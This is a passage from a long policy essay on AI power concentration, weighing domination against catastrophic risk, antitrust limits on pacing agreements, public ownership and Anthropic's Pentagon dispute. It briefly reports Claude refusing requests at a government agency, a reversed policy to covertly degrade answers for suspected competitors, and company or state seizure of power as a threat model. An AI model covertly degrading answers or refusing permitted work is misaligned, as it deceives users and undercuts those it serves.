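| Does the objection survive a benevolent holder? | Mostly | Partly |
| Does it need a forecast? | Sometimes, of how much people will rely on AI | Yes, of how likely and how bad a disaster is |
| Does it apply now? | Yes, for some people | Mainly to more capable systems |
| Does it count against states too? | Yes, if citizens do not control them | Yes |
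| Could it favour more concentration? | Occasionally | Often |

Good intentions make a coup less likely, but a well-meaning developer can still have an accident, lose a model to thieves or get a worse chief executive. Stead and Hobbs write that power gained through AI causes harm only when someone uses it in a way that disempowers others. Pettit would answer that even a kind master dominates his slave. Kolodny's version of the complaint is less robust to good intentions, because people may not be inferior to an owner who never acts superior.

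The objection to companies' rule-making does not depend on a forecast, because companies already write rules for hundreds of millions of users. The objection about dependence does rely on a forecast when it concerns hospitals that might be unable to work without AI in ten years. The argument about coups also relies on one, since no company's AI can yet replace an army, although the break-ins of 2026 show that some smaller dangers already exist.

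Both kinds of argument count against a government agency that controls the best AI without effective oversight. 80,000 Hours warns that stricter government supervision of AI companies could make a coup by a company harder but a coup by officials easier.

The four complaints could also sometimes favour concentration, though less obviously. Pettit cares about who controls power, and one tightly regulated company may dominate people less than ten companies that answer to nobody. He also has a reason to limit how many people have hacking tools, because a criminal who can break into a clinic's records with little fear of arrest dominates the clinic too.

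### One firm or ten

Suppose that a single cautious firm would have a 0.1% chance of seizing power in any year. The alternative is ten firms that are each too weak to seize power, but each has an independent 0.05% yearly chance of releasing something catastrophic. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Now suppose the single firm appoints a more ambitious chief executive, which raises its chance of seizing power to 1%.

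| Arrangement | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One cautious firm | 0.1% | 2% |
| Ten firms | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| One ambitious firm | 1% | 18% |

If a seizure of power and a catastrophic release are equally bad, then on risk alone the cautious firm is better than the ten firms, and the ten are better than the ambitious firm. The complaint about domination is equally strong against either single firm, because the same laws, contracts and auditors could restrain it, so its customers have the same control over its power. If the risk had risen because the firm had dismissed its auditors, the complaint would have been stronger too.

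The cautious firm's advantage over the ten disappears if a seizure of power is more than five times as bad as a release, perhaps because it would last for generations. It can also disappear if the ten firms' failures have a common cause. For example, if all ten hired the same contractor and a bug in that contractor's work was the only danger, the chance of a release would be 0.05%, half the cautious firm's risk. However, ten releases at once might do more harm than one.

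### Whether the risk argument already counts domination

Once a seizure of power is on the list of catastrophes, the complaint about domination is redundant for the seizure itself. If the estimated harm already includes a whole country's subjection, adding domination counts that subjection twice.

But the cautious firm does not seize power in 99.9% of years, and the risk calculation includes no harm from those years. A clinic that relies on the firm is still subject to whatever the firm decides, and the historian still cannot do her research if the firm forbids it. Carter would count these harms too, as long as there was some chance of interference, and Pettit would object even if there was none.

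The risk argument also needs a reason why a seizure of power would be a catastrophe. Suppose a company took over a government without bloodshed and ruled so well that everyone became rich and safe. 80,000 Hours gives some reasons to think that even this future would be much worse than it could have been. On some philosophical views, justice and political empowerment are valuable in themselves. A few rulers would also represent a narrower range of values. 80,000 Hours relies as well on the common intuition that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong, and admits that its more specific arguments feel "more brittle".

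Someone who rejected all these reasons could still fear that the ruler would turn cruel or make a terrible mistake. But if the ruler were certain to do neither, that person would have no reason to call the takeover a catastrophe. The claim that people should have a say in how they are governed is therefore part of the case against seizures of power, and also an objection to companies that never attempt one.

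### Choosing who gets a dangerous model

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public and instead offered it to about 50 vetted partners. The model, like the later Mythos 5, was unusually good at hacking. OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra in September, when Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking capabilities.

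The risk argument for restricting access to vetted partners is strong. If each of 50 vetted partners has a 0.1% yearly chance of misusing the model or letting it leak, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5%. With a thousand unvetted customers at 1% each, misuse or a leak is almost certain.

The political scientist Allison Stanger accepts that Anthropic may have acted responsibly. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) objects that one private firm made such an important decision alone, with no public deliberation and nobody to hold it accountable. A water company in Portugal that wanted to check its pumps for flaws, for instance, would have no right to apply for the model and nobody outside Anthropic to appeal to.

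Stanger's objection is compatible with the restriction. A public body could decide that operators of water systems, power grids and hospitals may apply, publish the criteria and hear appeals. If it chose the same 50 partners, the risk of misuse would be the same, but the decision would have public authority. Stanger proposes that people should have to prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous capabilities, much as drivers need a licence, while everything else stays open.

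Some conflict remains because public procedures are slow. A six-month procedure would use up most of the time defenders have before open-weight models catch up. It might also require disclosing which flaws the model can find.

Government involvement is not enough either. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models. The National Security Agency selects the models using classified tests. According to Stanger, officials sent the detailed rules privately to a handful of companies and will not publish them. She objects to this secrecy for the same reason she objects to Anthropic's decision. The Portuguese water company would have no more say under this scheme than before.

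Restrictions can also protect a company's business. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, discusses an Anthropic policy that could secretly make Claude's answers worse for people who seemed to be using it to train competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the decision itself than to how the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He also argues that restricting access can make AI less safe, because outside researchers find mistakes that a company's own staff miss. This is a good reason to give vetted researchers access, but a weak reason to give everyone a tool that can be used to hack hospitals.

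### Agreeing to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, sets out his three steps:

1. Developers give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to development.
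3. Governments extend the limits worldwide, with inspections.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The second step is the controversial one. Developers might agree, for example, that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass particular safety tests before anyone develops it further. They might also limit computing power for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

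A developer with close rivals has a reason to cut precautions, as in the racing model. An agreement between the developers would weaken that reason without merging the companies. But it would also let them act together, so customers could not escape a delay by switching to another developer.

Under American antitrust law, courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that an agreement to pause AI development could fall into this group, because competitors who agree to stop developing products are restricting output.

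Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work, but the Court rejected that defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since most victims of a catastrophe would have no dealings with the companies. But a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

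An expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the engineers' case to argue that antitrust agencies should not let other kinds of benefit offset harm to competition. If agencies made an exception for safety, they might have to make one for many other social aims. Hovenkamp gives a similar reason for keeping democracy out of antitrust. A judge who followed both would ignore the lives that an agreement to pause might save and the power it would give the companies.

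The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, there is little legal risk, but any of them can keep working. A contract among the companies would be firmer but legally much riskier. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test could still stop another company's product. Felstead points out that the commitments and checks that make a pause work are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

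On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver from antitrust law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

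The consumers treat the talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, so the companies could be sincere about safety and still lose. In late October the parties were disputing whether SpaceXAI could leave the case and go to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

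AI companies had meanwhile asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators tried to attach an antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). That exemption would not have settled the matter in Europe, where companies have nobody to ask for a waiver (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

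Officials who disagree about much else were united against the request. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, think existing law is sufficient. Kanter says it already allows legitimate safety work. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

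Part of the disagreement is about what "safety work" includes. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking the law. A warning that criminals have found a way around a model's safeguards is similar to that kind of information, while an agreement about release dates is much closer to what a cartel does.

Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies are already revising their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. But guidance only indicates what the agencies themselves are likely to prosecute, so the four consumers could have sued anyway.

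Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified capability levels. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and the limit would have the public authorisation that a private agreement lacks, at least in the United States. Amodei similarly calls regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing" in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

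That article opposes his plan because newcomers would be least able to afford compliance. If the article is right, a law could resolve the complaint about rule-making while making customers more dependent on the few companies that remain. Much would depend on whether the law covered only the most capable models, since a start-up that could afford to train one could probably afford to test it.

Congress has passed no such law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that several leading companies agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, but that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Like Anthropic's old pledge to pause, it lasts only as long as the companies keep to it.

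### How to weigh domination against risk

When an arrangement lowers the risk of catastrophe but increases domination, one approach is to put survival first. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed maximising the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb. Applied strictly, this rule would require putting the whole industry under one firm even if that only cut the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.499%.

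Putting survival first does not always favour the single firm. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to detect small differences, so a sensible version of the rule would treat differences smaller than the margin of error as ties. Ties would be common, and concerns about domination could then decide between the options. Bostrom also counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so a dictatorship that could never end might qualify.

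Another approach is to weigh domination against other harms and decide how much risk is worth accepting to avoid it. Compared with the ten firms, the cautious firm lowers the yearly risk by 0.4 percentage points. If either catastrophe would kill a million people, that is 4,000 fewer expected deaths a year. Societies accept some deaths for the sake of freedom, for instance by letting people drive for pleasure and climb mountains. But 4,000 deaths a year is a lot to accept to avoid a supplier that treats everyone well. Accepting them would be easier to justify if the firm could shut hospitals than if it could only withdraw a photo editor.

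A third approach sets limits that apply whatever the risk. Nozick held that people's rights restrict what anyone may do to them, even in pursuit of a good goal. Someone might similarly argue that a government must never place its citizens under a company that nobody can check, however many disasters this would prevent. But Nozick left open whether rights still apply when violating them would avert "catastrophic moral horror", and supporters of a single developer say they want to prevent such a horror.

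Many people who believe in such limits would allow an exception for a large enough danger, but they would then have to decide how strong the evidence must be. A measured 5% chance of disaster might justify an exception even if a guessed 5% would not, especially if the guess comes from the company that would gain the power.

The choice is rarely as stark as in the example of one firm or ten. 80,000 Hours points out that regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could reduce the other dangers of AI without a benevolent dictatorship. It adds that a struggle to become the sole developer could itself increase the danger, because the losers would have so much at stake. Some measures help with both problems. For example, an audit for tampering in a model can reveal a plot as well as a fault in training. People have reason to try such measures before accepting a monopoly,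 however they weigh domination against risk.

An emergency leaves less choice. If a company discovers that its new model can disable power grids, it should block access to the model without waiting for a public hearing. But the emergency does not justify leaving the company in charge of access for years. The restriction could lapse after 60 days unless a public body renewed it, and the hearing could take place within that time.

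## Transferring control to the state or the public

If a public body had to renew a company's emergency restrictions, the company would still own the model and decide nearly everything else about it. Some philosophers would go further and make the public an owner. Public ownership might change less than it seems. A clinic that depends on OpenAI would depend just as much on a ministry that took over the company, and the ministry could cut the clinic off just as quickly.

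Pettit calls domination by private parties *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*. He wants a state strong enough to prevent *dominium*, but a state that strong can dominate people itself. So the value of public ownership depends on what the public gets from it (money, control or both) and on who controls the government that acts for the public.

### Furendal's four rationales

In *Collective ownership of AI*, Furendal (2024) gives four reasons for moving some ownership of AI to the public. He presents them as separate reasons that people can combine, not as steps in one argument.

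One argument for public control is that it could give people a fair return for shared data. AI companies train their models on what other people wrote, drew and photographed, mostly without paying them. Licences could fix this for some artists, such as the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, whose work users noticed image generators often imitated in 2022. But one person's posts and clicks are worth almost nothing alone. Most people who sell their data through companies set up to help them do so earn only $5 to $15 a month. Many people also agreed to a website's terms before most people had heard of training data. When the forum Stack Overflow sold AI developers access to answers that programmers had been writing since 2008, it pointed to a clause that made the answers its property.

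Furendal therefore treats the data as a commons, like a village pasture that companies have fenced off. Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that people deserve compensation when others turn land into private property and they lose access to it, and he proposed a grant for everyone at 21. Furendal accepts that this rationale supports only a claim to compensation. A tax on AI companies that funded a basic income would satisfy that claim without changing who owns the companies or giving the public a vote on how they are run.

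The next rationale is to protect welfare institutions, which rely heavily on income tax. If a worker who paid $12,000 a year in tax loses her job to a machine and draws $15,000 a year in benefits, the government is $27,000 a year worse off, and the machine pays no income tax. Governments could tax capital or land instead, and Furendal thinks that might work. He expects little from voluntary schemes such as the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by companies to give away part of any enormous future profits. He sees the advantage of public ownership as political. Many people resent taxes as the seizure of someone's earnings, whereas a citizen who owns part of a company is only collecting her dividend. That may be too hopeful, since a law that forces companies to hand over shares could also look like seizure.

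Both of these rationales are about money, whereas the third, democratic control of AI, is about who makes decisions. Voters can already influence AI companies through the laws their representatives pass. Furendal replies that nobody elected the people who run the companies, and that it is not enough for those people's aims to match the public's. Citing Dahl's comparison of companies with states, he suggests state-run AI companies, or seats on company boards for civil society groups. But a legislature can authorise rules for a company it doesn't own, so this rationale supports public authority over some decisions more clearly than it supports public ownership.

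Furendal finds the last rationale, protecting democracy from AI's owners, the most compelling. Like Lindblom, he worries that politicians drop laws that might drive investment away. Taxes could repay people for their data and fund the welfare state, and regulation could give voters some control, but both need a government that can make the companies comply. If the companies became strong enough to undermine any tax or rule, the public would need to take part in the companies' own decisions.

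Transferring ownership also requires a law, and a company that can defeat a tax can probably defeat its own nationalisation. The argument works better as a reason to act early, before companies have that much power. Furendal does stress that the industry is young.

### Objections about data and innovation

A sceptic can object that nobody has enclosed the data, because data are non-rival, meaning that one company's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Furendal suggests on the critic's behalf that a stream is a better comparison than a pasture. AI companies build power stations on the stream and own the electricity, but the water still flows on to anyone else who wants to build one.

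Furendal answers that the first builders gathered online text on terms nobody will get again. Until about 2022, people had written nearly all of that text, and most of it was free to collect. Since then, websites have started to charge and machine-written text has spread. If chatbots take readers away from newspapers, there will also be fewer journalists writing good articles. That brings the case closer to Nozick's water hole. But developers of open-weight models are only a few months behind the leaders, so latecomers have evidently found enough data. Furendal also expected that models trained on other models' output might get steadily worse. Developers have since used a lot of this output while their models kept improving, so this part of his answer is weaker than it looked in 2024.

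Another objection to public ownership is that it would slow innovation. Industry released 108 foundation models in 2023, while universities released 28. Training had become too expensive for most universities. By one estimate, Google's original Transformer model cost about $900 to train in 2017, and its Gemini Ultra model cost about $190 million in 2023.

Furendal replies that private research builds on publicly funded science, and that a public project the size of the Apollo programme could compete with companies in money and prestige. He adds that the public should decide how fast AI advances. Some citizens might think it wasteful for several companies to build nearly identical models at great expense. His point about speed is the strongest, because it would hold even if public laboratories were worse than private ones. But a country that voted to go slowly would still be affected by the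 AI that faster countries built.

### Four forms of public ownership

Public ownership can take very different forms, and each of these already exists somewhere:

| Form | What the public gets | Example | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | Control of a whole company | The French electricity company EDF, fully state-owned since 2023 | About €9.7 billion for the last 16% of the shares |
| Publicly funded research | A model that anyone can use | Apertus, an open-weight model from Swiss public institutions (2025) | 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens |
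| Public option | Another supplier at a fixed price | India's subsidised computing service for AI | About 38,000 chips in late 2025, for roughly 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour |
| Citizens' fund | A share of profits and a few votes | Norway's sovereign wealth fund | About $2 trillion, or 1.5% of the world's listed shares |

No government has nationalised a leading AI developer, so any example of nationalisation has to come from another industry. India's service for hiring out AI chips is only partly public, because private companies own the chips and the government pays part of the hiring cost.

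Nationalisation gives a government the most control but leaves users with the same number of suppliers, while a public option adds one. If its rules differed from the companies', a public option could help the historian whom all five developers turned away. An open-weight model from a public laboratory would help her even if the government disapproved of her research. But a public option would struggle to match the companies' scale. India's whole AI programme has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, while four American companies planned to spend at least $720 billion in 2026 alone. Apertus is well behind the best private models.

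A citizens' fund mainly provides money. Alaska's, which also began with oil revenue, paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Norway's may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares, so it cannot take control of one. In the version Furendal describes, companies hand over part of their profits as shares. If a company gives the fund new shares worth a fraction *r* of the existing ones every year, then after *t* years

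fund's stake = 1 − 1 / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

At 2% a year, the fund would own 18% of the company after ten years and would need 35 years to reach half. Even then a founder with special voting shares, like Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, might outvote it. The fund could give the public a share of AI's profits fairly soon, but it is far too slow to bring AI under democratic control within a decade.

### When Pettit accepts state power

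Pettit accepts a powerful state if citizens control it equally, and firmly enough that they can attribute an unwelcome decision to bad luck. In *On the People's Terms* he adds that their control must not depend on the government's willingness to cooperate.

A state-owned AI developer could meet these conditions. Parliament might vote on the model's main rules, an independent tribunal might hear appeals from users, and voters might replace the ministers in charge. A secret project that reported only to the president would not meet them, even though the president was elected. This gives anyone who shares Pettit's view a reason to be wary of the single national project that some Americans want.

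The conditions also protect only citizens. Furendal points out that nationalising Silicon Valley's largest companies might give Americans more power, but most of the world would still have no say.

### What the Pentagon asked for

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is a hard case for anyone who would rather trust the state than a company. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".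 Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass surveillance of citizens incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's AI is too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital.

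The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide what the military does than about what it would do.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on emergency production, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei noted that these threats conflicted, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it.

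Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He made the designation formal on 3 March. Anthropic estimated that these measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

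### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she saw no sign of any. Once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, switch it off or see what the military asks it. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

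The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the other case, under a 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court declined to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation, two to one. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, but said the law was about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse military tasks.

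Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the two courts did not contradict each other about Anthropic's motives. The majority read the 2018 law as not requiring a bad motive, while the dissenting judge thought it did. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused requests at one agency. Another firm's note, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that Anthropic later fixed this.

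The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse thought it would probably grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The full court had overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

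### A private veto or a check on the state

Anthropic's refusal is a good example for people who object to private rule-making. Americans elect a president to command the armed forces and a Congress to decide what surveillance is legal, but they did not elect Amodei. If the law on buying personal data is too weak, as he says, Congress should fix it, and a company that fixes it by contract has made policy without authority. Even people who like these two restrictions might object if a supplier refused to let its model help defend Taiwan because it had factories in China. The Pentagon also said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials phoned to ask, which would be an alarming arrangement in a war.

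Part of this argument fails against the restriction on weapons. A manufacturer that says its aircraft cannot safely fly above a certain height is reporting what it knows about its product, and Anthropic claimed similar knowledge about Claude. Anthropic also said it did not want a role in operational decisions. But knowing how a model works does not make a company an authority on how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

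The opposite reading starts from the worry that AI could replace people who might refuse an order, as the Soviet officers did in 1991. If AI watches the population in place of human agents, its developer may be one of the few parties left that can refuse. The citizens being watched cannot easily object, since they are unlikely to know about it. The government's response also suggests why a check is necessary. It could have bought another company's model, but it tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor, and a court found that it did so to punish criticism. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that the ruling would let any administration punish "any company that falls out of favor".

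A company's refusal is a fragile check, though. Anthropic could change its mind, as it did about its pledge to pause, and citizens have no more control over the check than over the power it is meant to restrain. Rivals can also take the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

A company's power to block government work by refusing it depends on how many other suppliers there are. If each supplier independently has a 50% chance of refusing a request, a government with one supplier faces a 50% chance that nobody will do the work. With five suppliers, that chance is about 3%. Competition therefore makes a company's veto less of a threat to elected government, but also less useful against a government that abuses its power. A single supplier could stop a surveillance programme, but it could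 also stop a legitimate defence. Since refusal is most effective as a check when the supplier is most powerful, it is a poor reason to leave that power in private hands. A law against mass surveillance would bind the government whichever company it bought from, and citizens could defend that law in court and at elections.

Until such a law exists, there is a good case for letting companies refuse and letting the government buy elsewhere, because neither side then has command over the other. This would not be enough if only one company could supply something the military really needed. In that case, compulsion under an act of Congress would be easier to defend than a punishment announced on social media.

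Nationalisation would have removed Anthropic's veto. Staff could still have resigned or complained, but the organisation that built Claude and the one that wanted to use it would have answered to the same president.

### When companies and governments share interests

Critics doubt the assumption behind both readings that companies and the state are separate enough to oppose each other. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that the federal government and the biggest AI companies have made exclusive deals over land and government contracts that keep power among a few players. Its short article does not give the terms of these deals, so it offers little evidence of how exclusive the deals are.

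Some links between the government and technology companies are better documented. In June 2025 the US Army made senior technologists from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir officers in its reserve. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian to advise the Pentagon on military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. Both men's companies sell to the military. Three watchdog groups have sued over the project's secrecy, and a judge called its work "entirely opaque", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on the main claims. The non-profit that runs the project says taking part gives companies no advantage in winning contracts.

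Anthropic and the government kept working together during their dispute. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the company was discussing its Mythos model with the White House, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. The government needed the model, and Anthropic wanted the government's business. But the relationship was unequal, as Anthropic learned again in June when the government made it switch off its newest models.

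If a government and an AI company each benefit from the other's power, neither has much reason to restrain it. A ministry may go easy on a company whose model it relies on, and a company may agree to surveillance to keep a contract, especially after seeing the consequences Anthropic faced for refusing. Anthropic's dispute with the government is some evidence that the two sides have not merged, but other companies may learn from it not to refuse.

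Public ownership can make this worse, because a government that owns shares in a company loses money when it regulates that company strictly. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. If it held the same share of an AI developer, a safety rule that cut the developer's value by $50 billion would cost the government $5 billion. Norway limits this problem at home by having its fund invest only abroad. An American citizens' fund for AI would find it hard to do the same, since most of the leading developers are American.

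## Limits on private firms and the objection each one answers

A government can leave an AI company in private hands but limit what it may buy, whom it may refuse, or which decisions it may make without review. Such limits can reduce a company's size or its freedom to act. A break-up reduces only size, since each part is as free as the whole was, while a duty to serve everyone takes away some of the company's freedom without making it smaller.

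The table gives the likely effect of each measure on the four complaints and on catastrophic risk:

| Measure | Dependence | Domination | Rule-making | Political influence | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking mergers | Helps | Helps a little | No effect | Helps a little | Mixed |
| Break-up | Helps | Helps if customers can switch | Little effect | Uncertain | Mixed |
| Separating cloud, models and applications | Helps | Helps a little | No effect | Little effect | Little effect |
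| Duty to serve on equal terms | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Helps a little | Worsens without exceptions |
| Portability and common interfaces | Helps | Helps those who can leave | No effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Duty of loyalty to the user | No effect | Helps against steering | No effect | Helps | Little effect |
| Outside audit and a right to challenge | No effect | Helps | Helps most | Helps a little | Helps |

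### Blocking mergers and breaking companies up

Under merger control, companies report large purchases to a competition authority before completing them, and the authority can forbid a deal or attach conditions to it. This takes less work than a break-up, because the two companies have not yet combined their staff and systems.

An authority might want to block deals like SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which led OpenAI to give notice, on grounds of dependence. Blocking mergers may also restrain political influence slightly, if Cowgill and colleagues are right that mergers increase lobbying. But it cannot help when companies grow without buying others or buy only a stake. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, without taking them over. The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, has therefore urged regulators to cancel restrictive partnerships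 as well as block mergers.

Breaking up an AI developer would differ from breaking up an oil company because a model can be copied. Each of Standard Oil's refineries could go to only one successor in 1911, but two halves of OpenAI could both start with GPT-6 Astra. Customers would gain a second supplier whose model behaved exactly like the first, and they could switch between the two with almost no effort or expense. A court would still have to divide the researchers and the chips.

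Because both halves would start with the same model, a hidden fault would affect both, and both would refuse the historian until one changed its policy. The effect on racing could be worse, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model a narrow lead leaves little room for precautions, and two equal halves would have no lead. But neither half could easily get far enough ahead to seize power, so the table marks a break-up as mixed on catastrophic risk. Its effect on political influence is uncertain because the halves might fund opposite sides in an election or join the same trade association.

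### Keeping suppliers out of their customers' business

The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. Without the ban, a railway that owned a coal mine could have delayed a rival mine's coal. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the same principle to AI, above all by separating cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it, so Google could not own both its cloud business and Gemini. A cloud company would sell computing capacity much as a utility sells electricity, and would have no model of its own to favour.

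A regulator can enforce this separation rule fairly easily, because it only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. But a cloud company without a model can still choose its customers, or charge some of them a ruinous price. Amazon stopped hosting Parler even though it was not promoting a rival social network. Separation removes one motive for dropping a clinic's AI developer but leaves the power to do it, so it helps only a little with domination. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore also want equal-access rules.

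A second possible boundary is between models and applications. Ramzanali and Wheeler object to model developers using control of the model against competitors, but not to their selling applications. The boundary would also be awkward to define, because it is hard to say where a model ends and a chatbot begins.

### Serving everyone on equal terms

A duty to serve requires a company to accept anyone who asks for service and to charge similar customers the same price. Railways and telephone companies had to publish their prices, called tariffs, and keep to them. The price rule is essential because a company could otherwise agree to serve everyone but charge a fee that nobody could pay.

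The European Commission thought Meta had done something like this with WhatsApp. Meta banned rival AI assistants from it, then offered to let them back in for a fee. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigated. Meta replied that OpenAI and other huge companies would now get for free a product that many European businesses pay for.

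Ramzanali and Wheeler want similar rules for the models themselves. The rules would bar a developer from giving a competitor worse prices, speed or quality, cutting it off for competing, or using its data to copy its product. Anthropic's withdrawal from Windsurf would be an easy case, because Anthropic was open about its reason. The Cursor case would be much harder, because a regulator would have to decide whether OpenAI was worried about its contracts or was protecting its own coding tool.

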